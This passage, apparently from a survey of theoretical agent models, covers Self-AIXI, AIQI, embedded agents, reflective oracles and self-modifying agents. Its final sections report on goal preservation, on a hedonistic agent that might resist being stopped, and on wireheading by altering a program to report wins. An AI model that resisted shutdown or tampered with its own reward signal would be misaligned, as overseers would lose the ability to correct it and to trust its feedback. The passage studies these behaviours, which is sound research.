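The maximum on the right may belong to an action that the agent never takes, and the agent's experience does not limit the gap after such an action. Catt and colleagues therefore assume that the policy is "sensible off-policy". On average over the agent's histories, the gap after the worst action must be at most $1+\alpha$ times the gap after the agent's own action, for some $\alpha$ with $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$. The average gap to the optimum is then at most

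$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, this is $10\beta$ if $\alpha=0$ and $100\beta$ if $\alpha=0.1$. The proof fails when $\alpha$ reaches about 0.11. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments.

These averages assume that $\xi$ generates the percepts. The result also holds in the true environment $\mu$ because $\xi$ dominates $\mu$. If $\mu$ has a starting weight of 0.01 in $\xi$, the expected gap under $\mu$ is at most 100 times the expected gap under $\xi$, so it also goes to zero.

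Two further theorems need more assumptions about behavior that the agent does not show. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's reward in $\mu$ itself approaches AIXI's, assuming that $\xi$ learns to predict what would happen if AIXI took over from Self-AIXI. They also prove that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing whenever some suitable policy is, assuming that after every history $\zeta$ does nearly as well under $\xi$ as that policy does. They have not yet found interesting classes that satisfy this second assumption.

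### Sink or swim

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects to both of the main theorem's assumptions about the agent. Catt and colleagues require $\mathcal P$ to contain $\pi_S$ but give no example of such a class, which they list as a limitation. Later work has used reflective oracles to supply one.

Wyeth also objects that the off-policy condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* proves a version of the convergence result with reflective oracles, but leaves this condition aside and notes that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

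Wyeth illustrates the objection with an example he credits to Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher. An agent lives on one island and would rather live on another. It can jump into the water and swim across, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1, and drowning is worth 0. AIXI plans both the jump and the swim, so it jumps in and swims across.

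Self-AIXI has to forecast what it would do in the water. If it gives a probability of 0.4 to swimming, jumping is worth

$$0.4\times1+0.6\times0=0.4$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent stays. If it did jump, it would then face a choice between swimming, worth 1, and sinking, worth 0, and it would swim. But the agent never enters the water, so it never learns this. Its self-model correctly predicts that it will stay on the island, and it loses 0.5 forever. Any credence in swimming below 0.5 has the same result.

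The one-step gap is zero in this example because staying is the best action given the agent's forecast. The gap between the optimum and $\zeta$ is 0.5 on the island and 0.6 in the water. With a discount factor of 0.9, their ratio of 1.2 exceeds the limit of 1.11, so the off-policy condition fails.

Catt and colleagues state the condition for the agent's policy $\pi_S$, but their proof applies it to the self-model $\zeta$. For $\pi_S$, the gap in the water is 0 because the agent would swim. The condition as stated therefore holds, but the agent never approaches the optimum, so the theorem needs the condition to hold for $\zeta$. Wyeth observes that this assumes it is already known that the agent would swim, although it has never jumped.

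AIXI can get stuck in a similar way, for example by never testing a lever that it believes is probably broken. But AIXI is unsure about its environment there, while the agent on the island may know everything about the sea and be unsure only about itself. The agent would lose this doubt if it planned all its later actions, as AIXI does. Wyeth points out that it could then no longer account for the possibility that something might interfere with its actions. That possibility can be a good reason to stay on the island, for example if the agent is a robot whose motors may fail in salt water.

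Planning any fixed number of steps ahead still fails if the crossing is long enough. An agent that optimizes two actions would jump, because it would choose the first stroke itself. But if the crossing takes ten strokes and the agent can sink at any of them, it again has to rely on its forecast for most of the way.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that have a self-model and plan any fixed number of steps ahead converge to optimal planning under additional assumptions about their beliefs. Some assumption of this kind is necessary even for broad, Solomonoff-style beliefs, because convergence fails with the universal priors from the previous section. These agents use a single mixture for actions and percepts, so the failure does not directly carry over to Self-AIXI. But it shows that a universal prior alone does not make an agent's forecasts about untried actions reliable.

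### A theorem about self-trust that failed

Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with a clearer one. His agent also optimizes one action at a time, but uses a single belief $\xi$ about actions and percepts, which a reflective oracle makes possible. Let $\psi$ be the true environment, which he assumes to be deterministic. The theorem was meant to show that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that if

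$$\xi\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}$$

then the agent's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. In other words, an agent that optimizes each action, and is confident that it will continue to do so, would be nearly optimal overall. If the agent knew exactly what it would do after every possible history, this would be true. Each of its choices would be the best one given its real later choices, and a policy with this property is optimal.

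Wyeth later added a note to the theorem calling it "currently broken". The proof rewrites the agent's value as a sequence of best choices. This is valid only if the agent values every available action correctly, but the agent may underestimate the actions it does not take.

In the island example, suppose the agent stays on the island and is 99 percent confident in the correct hypothesis about itself and its environment. Because it stays, that hypothesis gives jumping a probability of 0. The agent's forecast of what would follow a jump therefore depends only on the other 1 percent of its belief. If this remainder gives swimming a probability of 0.4, the agent values jumping at 0.4 and stays. Raising its confidence to 99.9999 percent does not change this, so no $\delta>0$ is small enough.

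Jumping would be equally consistent. If the agent jumps, the correct hypothesis predicts that it jumps and swims, so jumping is worth nearly 1, which gives the agent good reason to jump. Either solution is possible, depending on the oracle. Wyeth thinks the theorem is false as stated but suggests that specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might repair it.

### Occasional random actions

Kim and Lee avoid the off-policy condition by adding exploration. Their version of Self-AIXI picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability $\tau$, and otherwise takes the action with the highest $Q^\zeta_\xi$. This is $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. With $|\mathcal A|$ actions, each has a probability of at least $\tau/|\mathcal A|$ at every step.

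Accurate forecasts of the agent's own future then have to include accurate forecasts of what follows each action. Suppose the agent's probability for every future event is within $\beta$ of the true one. For an action that has probability 0, this puts no limit on the error in what the agent expects afterwards. For an action with probability 0.005, the average error is at most $2\beta/0.005=400\beta$. For any particular sequence of $n$ actions, it is at most

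$$2\beta\left(\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\tau}\right)^{n}$$

The merging theorem implies that $\beta$ goes to zero, so this bound also goes to zero for any fixed $n$. On the island, with two actions and $\tau=0.01$, the agent jumps about once in 200 steps even if it expects to drown. It then swims, unless another random choice makes it sink.

The rest of the proof concerns the true environment $\mu$ and the agent's actual policy $\pi$. The one-step gap is now

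$$\delta_1(h)=\max_aQ^\pi_\mu(h,a)-V^\pi_\mu(h)$$

This is the most the agent could gain by changing its next action and then continuing as it actually would. On the island, Self-AIXI without exploration has a $\delta_1$ of 0.5, because it would actually swim. An agent that values actions accurately and chooses the best one except when it explores has a $\delta_1$ of at most $2\tau$.

The global gap $\delta_\infty=V^*_\mu-V^\pi_\mu$ is at most the one-step gap plus $\gamma$ times the expected global gap one step later. Kim and Lee apply this inequality $L$ times:

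$$\delta_\infty(h_{<t})\;\le\;\gamma^L+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^l\,\mathbb E'\left[\delta_1(h'_{<t+l})\right]$$

The average $\mathbb E'$ is over the percepts that would follow if, at each step, the agent took the action whose value under optimal play most exceeds its value under the agent's own policy. The term $\gamma^L$ accounts for everything after step $L$. Catt and colleagues needed their off-policy condition because the agent may never take these actions. With exploration, every path of $L$ steps has a positive probability, so the agent's estimates eventually become accurate along it.

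These inequalities imply that the gap of $\varepsilon$-greedy Self-AIXI is eventually at most about

$$\frac{2\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

which is $20\tau$ for a discount factor of 0.9. An exploration rate of 0.005 therefore keeps the gap at 0.1 or below in the long run. The theorem still requires $\mathcal M$ to contain the environment and $\mathcal P$ to contain the agent's policy. In other respects it is stronger than the original claim. It holds with probability 1, and it compares the agent with the best policy in the true environment instead of with AIXI. But the bound does not go to zero unless $\tau$ does, since the agent never stops taking random actions.

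### AIQI, an agent without a model of its environment

Kim and Lee developed this proof for their model-free agent AIQI. AIQI predicts each action's return (its discounted future reward) and usually takes the action with the highest expected return. It also explores at rate $\tau$.

AIQI has no model of the world, but it must predict itself because its return depends on its later actions. Its hypothesis class must contain the true distribution of returns under its own policy, and that policy depends on its predictions. A reflective oracle can supply such a class if the agent is allowed to break ties at random.

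An agent that predicts returns sees each one only after all the rewards in it have arrived. AIQI computes each return from the next $H$ rewards and rounds it down to one of $M$ levels. It inserts these returns into its record only at every $N$-th step, so that each return is complete before the agent needs it. It keeps $N$ such records, one for each possible starting point, and uses them in turn.

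AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal if its class contains the required distribution of returns and its settings satisfy

$$\tau\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\quad M\ge\frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\quad \gamma^H\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\quad N\ge H+\log_\gamma\frac{\varepsilon}{5}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exploration rate may be at most 0.001, and the agent needs at least 1,000 return levels. The horizon is 66 steps, because $0.9^{66}$ is just below 0.001. The period must be at least 104 steps, which is the horizon plus 38 more, because $\log_{0.9}0.02\approx37.1$. At step 1,000, for example, the agent uses a record with returns from steps 896, 792 and so on. The return from step 896 is complete at step 961, which leaves 38 steps to spare. The proof requires these spare steps because it involves what the agent would predict up to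 38 steps later.

The settings divide the permitted gap of 0.1 into five equal parts:

| Source of error | What limits it | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Exploration rate of 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Rounding of returns | 1,000 levels | 0.02 |
| Rewards beyond the horizon | Horizon of 66 steps | 0.02 |
| Stopping the chain of inequalities after 39 steps | Period of 104 steps | 0.02 |
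| Errors in prediction | Enough experience | 0.02 |

The theorem does not specify how much experience is enough, and its proof requires the agent's error $\beta$ to be extremely small. With two actions available, the chance of taking a particular sequence of 39 actions purely through exploration is $0.0005^{39}$, or about $10^{-129}$. For the proof to cover even such unlikely sequences, $\beta$ must fall below about $5\times10^{-130}$. An actual agent may do well much sooner, since it does not have to find good actions by chance alone, but the theorem does not establish this.

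Kim and Lee also built a computable version of AIQI. For rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, they used a horizon and period of 4 steps, 9 return levels and an exploration rate that falls to 0.01. The theorem does not apply to these settings. For instance, with 9 levels it would require $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ above 1, which is impossible for any useful $\varepsilon$.

The theoretical guarantee extends to several AIQI agents in one environment, if each agent's class contains the return distribution it needs. Then, with probability 1, all of them always play $\varepsilon$-best responses to one another from some time on. This is stronger than the previous section's result for Thompson sampling, which allows serious mistakes to continue, though ever more rarely.

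### Learning from another agent's history

Kim and Lee's proof that AIQI is not self-optimizing uses a counterexample that resembles the island. In its simplest form, the environment has two-step episodes. Playing action 1 twice earns a reward of 1 at the end. Playing action 1 and then something else earns 0, and starting with any other action earns 0.3.

Suppose another policy generates the history, and after starting with action 1 it plays action 1 again only 15 percent of the time. In that history, starting with action 1 earns 0.15 on average, and starting with any other action earns 0.3. AIQI learns these averages, so it prefers to start with another action. But if AIQI started with action 1, it would itself choose action 1 again and earn 1.

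AIXI would use the same history to learn how the environment responds to each pair of actions, then plan to play action 1 twice. Self-AIXI could also learn the environment correctly, but its self-model would learn to predict the other policy's actions, which would give the same misleading value of 0.15. Catt and colleagues therefore need an extra assumption about $\zeta$ to prove that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing.

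### What exploration costs when there are traps

By exploring at random, the island agent learns that it can swim, but it also occasionally sinks. More generally, an agent that explores at a constant rate will eventually enter any trap that stays within reach, even one it already knows about.

Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the agent presses a button, and 0 from then on. The best policy never presses the button and has value 1. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.001, the agent presses it with probability 0.0005 per step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value before pressing is about 0.995, so the gap is only 0.005, well within the permitted 0.1. After the press, no policy can get any reward, so the gap is 0. The agent therefore meets the standard of strong asymptotic 0.1-optimality throughout, even though it has an even chance of pressing the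 button within about 1,390 steps and a 99.3 percent chance within 10,000.

A lower exploration rate delays this outcome but does not prevent it. Discounting hides the danger, because a disaster that will probably come a thousand steps from now counts for almost nothing. Catt and colleagues mention that agents satisfying stronger forms of asymptotic optimality "die with certainty", and they chose to compare Self-AIXI with AIXI instead.

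Kim and Lee suggest studying agents that explore more selectively, such as knowledge-seeking agents. Like Inq, such an agent would have no reason to press a button whose effect it already knows, but it may still press an unfamiliar one.

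## Agents whose model of the world includes themselves

Self-AIXI learns about its own policy only from its actions, and about its environment only from its percepts. Such an agent cannot treat its own choice as evidence about a copy of itself, unless it mistakes the connection between the two for cause and effect. Meulemans and colleagues therefore study agents that hold a single belief about both themselves and their environment.

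### From environments to universes

A universe $\lambda$ gives the probability of every history, including the actions in it. Its probabilities for actions describe the agent, and its probabilities for percepts describe the rest of the world, including any other agents and the way they learn. An embedded Bayesian agent has a mixture $\rho$ over universes. When it considers taking action $a$ after history $h$, it first reweights them:

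$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

A universe gains weight if the agent would be especially likely to take action $a$ in it. The agent then uses the new weights to predict the next percept. Joint AIXI reasons the same way, but nobody has shown that its class of universes contains the one it inhabits. Reflective oracles provide a class that contains the agent's own universe.

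The agent plans all its later actions under its predictions, and Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting policy an embedded best response. An action can raise the agent's expected reward by causing something good, or by being evidence that the agent lives in a good universe. Under causal decision theory, only the first effect counts, so the agent would not reweight the possible universes based on its own action.

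The reweighting affects predictions only if the prior links policies to environments. For a universe that combines policy $\pi$ with environment $\nu$, the strength of the link is

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Here $w(\pi)$ is the total weight of all universes with policy $\pi$, and $w(\nu)$ is the total weight of all universes with environment $\nu$. If $S=0$ for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs. Links can arise because two agents share an origin, such as two AI systems built on one base model, or because they found the same solution to a similar problem.

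Links between policies and environments can also make learning faster. In the earlier example of a deterministic policy and environment, each with weight 1/1024, separate beliefs gave a limit of 20 mistakes. If the two occur only together, their universe also has weight 1/1024, so $S=10$ and the limit falls to 10 mistakes.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, with these rewards for the agent:

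| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

The causal argument for defecting is that defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. The evidential argument for cooperating is that two copies in the same situation will make the same choice, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

An agent may be unsure whether its opponent is a copy. Let $\beta$ be its probability that the opponent has the same policy, and suppose that any other opponent would cooperate with probability $c$. The expected advantage of cooperating is then

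$$2\big(\beta+(1-\beta)c\big)-\big(\beta+(1-\beta)(1+2c)\big)=2\beta-1$$

So the agent cooperates if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues extend this to repeated play between two identical agents that do not know they are identical. Each cares only about the current round, so fear of retaliation plays no part. Each starts with probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and otherwise treats the two policies as independent draws from the same prior. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in the first $k$ rounds if its opponent does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection,

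$$\beta=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m_k}$$

Each round of matching actions favors the copy hypothesis, because two independent policies would have to match by chance.

Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and $m_k=0.05+0.95\times2^{-k}$. Then $\beta$ is about 0.40 after three rounds and 0.504 after four. The agents therefore defect in the first four rounds and cooperate from then on. With the same $m_k$ but $\alpha$ below about 0.048, they would defect forever, because 5 percent of the prior's weight is on policies that always defect against a defector.

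Whether the agents cooperate thus depends on the total weight the prior gives to copies. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor supports a large $\alpha$, since describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones of similar complexity. They also prove that the Solomonoff prior contains links of unlimited strength for every choice of universal machine. But neither argument determines the total weight on copies in a particular game.

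### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff to 3 by defecting. This reasoning assumes that one player's policy could change while the other's stayed the same, which is false if both run the same program.

An embedded equilibrium replaces this assumption with an explicit distribution $q$ over the universes consistent with the known links between the agents. All players know $q$ and one another's policies. The true universe determines the consequences of actions that a player might take, while $q$ determines the consequences of actions that the player never takes. The policies form an embedded equilibrium if each is a best response when consequences are determined this way.

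For example, let $q$ assign probability 0.99 to mutual cooperation and 0.01 to mutual defection. If both players cooperate, each expects the other to defect if it does, so defecting would earn 1 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium. If $q$ instead held the other player's cooperation fixed, defecting would earn 3 and the equilibrium would disappear. The concept thus depends on someone specifying the links correctly.

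A subjective embedded equilibrium drops the shared $q$. Each player has its own belief $\rho^i$ and must satisfy two conditions:

- **Best response:** Its policy is an embedded best response to $\rho^i$.
- **Uncontradicted beliefs:** The probabilities that $\rho^i$ gives to histories match those that the players and their environment actually produce.

In the $\varepsilon$ version, the probabilities in the second condition may differ from the true ones by up to $\varepsilon$ on any event.

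The main convergence theorem concerns players who repeat a game forever, observe every action and know their own rewards. It assumes that each player's belief has a grain of truth about the whole universe, including that player's own policy. Each belief must also give every finite history a positive probability, because otherwise the player could not calculate what would follow some of its actions. Every player must also follow an exact embedded best response.

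Under these assumptions, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the players' policies and beliefs form an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium for the rest of the game. The beliefs become accurate by the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, and the best-response condition holds by assumption. If all players also have the same mixture, their behavior approaches that of an $\varepsilon$-embedded equilibrium.

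A similar theorem covers unknown environments in which players observe different things. Their private histories can then correlate their actions, which the equilibrium concept allows. Agents that plan with a universal mixture over reflective-oracle universes satisfy the assumptions if the environment is also computable with the oracle.

### Correct predictions and poor choices

A subjective equilibrium requires accurate predictions only about what actually happens. An agent can meet both conditions and still lose reward forever because it is wrong about an action it never takes.

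This can happen even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with known rewards. Suppose an agent starts with $\alpha=0.6$, but its opponent is a simple program that always cooperates. The agent cooperates in the first round because $\beta$ is above one half. The opponent's action always matches the agent's, so $\beta$ never falls and the agent keeps cooperating. It predicts the whole game correctly and earns 2 per round, although defecting would earn 3. Its belief also has a grain of truth, because it gives some weight to two independent policies that always cooperate.

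In an unknown environment, the subjective concept rules out almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies, in any environment, form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives 1, but the agent always pulls left. As in the island example, even an agent that is almost certain of the true universe must use its remaining hypotheses to predict what pulling right would do, and these may all be universes where agents that pull right never get a reward.

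The problem resembles the dogmatic priors that can trap AIXI, but it can also arise just because the agent regards pulling the right-hand lever as a sign that it lives in a bad universe, even if it doesn't think that pulling the lever causes bad outcomes. Exploration could correct the error, but nobody has yet adapted Thompson sampling to these agents and proved that they then reach an embedded equilibrium in general environments.

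### One belief or two

Wyeth uses the name "self-reflective AIXI" for the agent in his broken self-trust theorem. This agent has a single belief, a reflective-oracle mixture $\xi$ over whole histories, which it also uses to predict its own later actions.

With reflective oracles, this single belief differs surprisingly little from Self-AIXI's two. Let $\psi$ be a mixture over environments and $\zeta$ a mixture over policies, both computable with the oracle, and let $\psi^\zeta$ be their combined belief about histories. The argument has two parts:

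1. A machine can generate histories by using $\zeta$ for the actions and $\psi$ for the percepts. This machine is one of the hypotheses in $\xi$, so $\xi$ dominates $\psi^\zeta$.
2. The oracle also makes $\xi$'s separate predictions for actions and percepts computable. The former define a policy in $\zeta$'s class and the latter an environment in $\psi$'s class, so $\psi^\zeta$ dominates $\xi$.

If each of the three hypotheses has weight 1/1024, then for every history

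$$\xi\ge\frac{1}{1024}\,\psi^{\zeta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\psi^{\zeta}\ge\frac{1}{1024^2}\,\xi$$

The second step does not work for the ordinary Solomonoff mixture, whose conditional predictions may lie outside its own class. A related problem is that joint AIXI may fail to learn from some action sequences.

The result is compatible with the unlimited links in Solomonoff priors, because two priors can link their hypotheses very differently and still produce similar mixtures. An agent with separate beliefs can represent a copy of itself as an environment that copies its action. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with starting weight $\alpha$ on such an environment cooperates under the same condition as before, but now because it believes that its action causes the other player's action.

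Two beliefs that agree up to a constant can still lead to different behavior. The bound allows only a limited number of sharp disagreements along the history that the agent produces. It does not limit disagreements about actions the agent never takes, so these can last forever. They can still affect behavior because agents compare actions before taking one.

### A robot in a radioactive room

Wyeth tests self-reflective AIXI on action corruption, in which something changes an agent's action after the agent chooses it but before it is executed. In an example he credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave.

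Suppose cleaning the corridor has value 0.5, and cleaning a radioactive room has value 0.9 if the robot behaves as intended and 0 if it malfunctions. If radiation causes a malfunction 60 percent of the time, entering the room is really worth

$$0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0=0.36$$

AIXI's history records the actions that the robot performed. After the robot drives into a wall, AIXI learns that driving into walls lowers its reward and plans not to do it next time. But its formula chooses later actions instead of forecasting them, so it cannot predict that the robot will drive into a wall anyway. It therefore keeps valuing the room at 0.9 and going back in.

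From the same history, self-reflective AIXI learns that it often malfunctions in such rooms. Its estimate of the room's value falls towards 0.36, and it stays in the corridor.

To make this precise, let $f$ be the process that corrupts actions and $f\circ\pi$ the behavior that results from policy $\pi$. Wyeth assumes that the policy, the environment $\nu$ and $f$ are all computable with the oracle, and that $f$ always leaves every action at least some fixed probability of occurring. Then

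$$Q_\xi(h,a)-Q^{f\circ\pi}_\nu(h,a)\to0$$

The agent's estimates therefore converge to the value of taking action $a$ now and being subject to the usual corruption later. This result depends heavily on the second assumption, which makes the agent explore even when it doesn't choose to. Without it, a robot that avoided a room might never find out that someone had removed the radiation.

Self-reflective AIXI also assumes that it controls its present action. If a fault always swaps a robot's left and right, an agent that prefers the result of going left will select left, and the robot will go right. Wyeth considers this acceptable, since a decision theory should identify the action we want if we have control. The agent still chooses well if its actions are sometimes entirely out of its control and otherwise have only a small chance of being randomly switched to another action.

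Wyeth and Hutter proposed another remedy, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI. At every step, the agent recalculates which actions it had intended and treats any difference between these and the recorded actions as part of the environment. It can therefore learn that it must select right to go left. It still plans its later actions, but can account for the effects of corruption when it does.

Corruption can also come from the agent's own thinking. Nate Soares, who criticizes AIXI as a model of real agents, described a box that gives an agent one prize, or ten if it solves a hard computational problem. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI could learn that heavy computation leads to lost prizes, if it controls its own computations. He suggests a harder version, in which overheating makes the machine take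 unintended actions.

### Planning later actions or predicting them

In the robot example, entering the room is worthwhile if the robot behaves as intended with probability above $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$. AIXI in effect sets this probability to 1, and experience can never lower it. A self-predicting agent estimates the probability from experience, but like the agent on the island, it may never correct a low estimate for something it has not tried. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off, because the planning that removes unjustified self-doubt also removes justified self-doubt.

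An agent that includes itself in its model of the world can still fail to account for its own malfunctions. Under the embedded best response of Meulemans and colleagues, the agent plans all its later actions and ignores its predictions of them. A robot that plans this way could learn to predict its malfunctions perfectly and still enter the room. The convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues would not apply to this robot, because its corrupted behavior is no longer a best response.

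Meulemans and colleagues get a general convergence guarantee by letting the number of planned steps grow without limit, which they do not get with a fixed number. But as the number grows, the agent relies less on its predictions of itself, so it does not notice any corruption within the planned steps.

Very accurate self-prediction may cause a problem. An agent that read its own source code could become almost certain of its next action, and would then have to evaluate the alternatives by conditioning on events it considers nearly impossible. The calculation remains defined because the reflective-oracle mixture never gives a finite history probability 0, but Wyeth leaves open how the agent would behave as these probabilities approach 0.

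### An agent made of bits in its world

All these agents still have a fixed decision rule and a clear sequence of actions and percepts. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes both in two steps. First, the agent shares storage with its environment, so the environment can alter its program. Then the environment also performs all the agent's computations. The agent becomes a pattern of bits in the environment and runs only as fast and as long as the environment's rules allow.

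Orseau and Ring define a measure of intelligence for such agents by combining Legg and Hutter's average over environments with Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which ranks programs by how well they do on a given machine. In outline, a definition of this kind selects

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\ell(\pi)\le l}V(\pi)$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of writing program $\pi$ into the world at the start, under some chosen belief about the world. The length limit $l$ ensures that an optimal program exists. There are only 2,047 strings of at most 10 bits, for instance, so at least one of them has the highest value.

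Little else follows from the definition alone. The maximization happens outside the world, before the program starts, so it need not correspond to anything the program does. In a world that gives reward as long as ten particular bits stay unchanged, those ten bits could be the optimal agent, even if they compute nothing. The usual convergence proofs do not apply, because they concern a single agent that keeps updating its beliefs, and here the world may overwrite the agent after one step. The choice of belief matters as much as for AIXI, since a different belief can make a different program optimal.

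Proving more requires additional assumptions about how the program reasons and what survives when it changes. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an attempt by Fallenstein and Soares to do this with formal logic. Their agent can modify itself and treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. They found that a naive design can reason incorrectly and put off an important task forever, because each version expects a later one to do it.

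## Whether an optimal agent would rewrite its policy or its goals

An agent that can rewrite itself has to compare its present program with possible replacements. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to keep its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. They also showed that the argument fails for agents that value the future in the wrong way.

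### Actions that choose the next program

In the standard model, an action affects only the environment. Everitt and colleagues add a second part to each action:

$$a_t=(\check a_t,\;\pi_{t+1})$$

The first part, $\check a_t$, is an ordinary action, such as moving a chess piece. The second part is the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that does not modify itself picks its current policy again, so $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t$.

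The action contains a name for the next policy, such as the text of a program, rather than the policy itself. Actions cannot include every policy, because policies are functions from histories to actions, and there are more of these functions than there are actions. Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent cannot choose them.

Learning from experience does not count as rewriting in this model, because a policy specifies an action for every possible history. A single fixed policy can therefore play badly at first and well after a thousand games.

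In a second version of the model, the agent's action sets its next utility function. A utility function $u$ gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and value is the expected discounted sum of these numbers, scaled as before. A reward-seeking agent is the special case in which utility equals the latest reward. Changing the utility function also changes the policy, because the agent's future self will do what is best for the new goal.

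Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent will achieve a value of 0.7 if it keeps its present goal of winning. If it switches, its new utility will always be 1, but it will stop trying to win and will achieve a value of only 0.2 as measured by its present goal.

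### Three ways to value a rewrite

Let $u$ and $\pi$ be the agent's present utility function and policy, $u'$ and $\pi'$ the ones its action selects, and $h'$ the history after the next percept. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{hedonistic}}&=\mathbb E\left[(1-\gamma)\,u'(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\right]\\
Q_{\text{ignorant}}&=\mathbb E\left[(1-\gamma)\,u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\right]\\
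Q_{\text{realistic}}&=\mathbb E\left[(1-\gamma)\,u(h')+\gamma V^{\pi'}(h')\right]
\end{aligned}$$

In each line, $V$ continues the calculation in the same way. The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, while the other two always use their present one. Only the realistic agent takes into account that the new policy will choose its later actions.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
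|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.7 | 1 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 0.7 | 0.7 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.7 | 0.2 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent switches because it expects to be fully satisfied afterwards. Everitt and colleagues prove that always switching to a utility of 1 is optimal for such an agent after every history. After the switch, every action is equally good by its new utility function. In the worst case, the agent cares only about staying in operation to enjoy its utility, which could make it hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not mind being shut down. They do not work out which would happen.

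The ignorant agent expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions, so it sees no difference between the two options. If it broke the tie with a fair coin, it would average 0.45 by its original goal. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed as separate from their environment, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant in this sense.

### The goal-preservation theorem

The theorem concerns an agent whose first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal under the realistic value function. Let $Q_1$ be the realistic value measured by the agent's initial utility function, and let $\pi_t$ be the policy that the agent has chosen for itself by step $t$. Then, on every history that the agent produces,

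$$Q_1\big(h_{<t},\pi_t(h_{<t})\big)=Q_1\big(h_{<t},\pi_1(h_{<t})\big)$$

Restoring the original policy would therefore never improve the agent's prospects, as measured by its original goal.

The theorem rules out only changes that lower the value the agent expects, so the agent may still rewrite itself. It could replace its code with a tidier version that makes the same choices. It could also adopt a different utility function if its behavior stayed optimal for the original one, for example by halving every utility. A new policy may also act badly after histories that the agent will never reach.

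The proof is by induction. Suppose an agent with an optimal policy is considering a successor that is optimal except after one percept, where it loses 0.1 in value. If that percept has probability 0.001 and the discount factor is 0.9, choosing this successor lowers the present value by $0.9\times0.001\times0.1=0.00009$. An exact maximizer will not accept even this small loss, because it could keep its original policy instead. The next policy must therefore be optimal, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

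Everitt and colleagues also show that any chain of self-rewriting programs acts in the world exactly as some fixed policy would. In their model, an agent therefore gains nothing by rewriting itself. The model leaves out how long programs take to run, so it doesn't cover one practical reason for rewriting them, which is to make them faster.

Hibbard (2011) had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent chooses the best combination of an action and a next policy, and keeps its present policy whenever that is among the best options. He proved that this agent never changes its policy. A strictly better policy would have to make a strictly better choice after some percept, but the agent always makes the best choice available. The agent can still learn, because it updates its beliefs from its history instead of choosing new beliefs for their future value.

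Hibbard's result depends on the rule for breaking ties. Everitt and colleagues point out that the result also holds for ignorant agents. In the chess example, the ignorant agent values both options at 0.7, so it would keep its goal under Hibbard's rule but might not under another. Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to realistic agents however they break ties.

The theorem has three main premises. First, the agent plans perfectly and knows what each rewrite would do. Second, its beliefs and utility function do not depend on which rewrites it has made. Third, it judges the future by its present goal.

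### Keeping the goal but changing the percepts

The chess agent can satisfy the third premise and still stop playing chess. If its goal is to receive high rewards, it can wirehead, for example by altering the chess program to report a win after every move. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule this out, because it covers changes to the utility function but not to the percepts the function evaluates.

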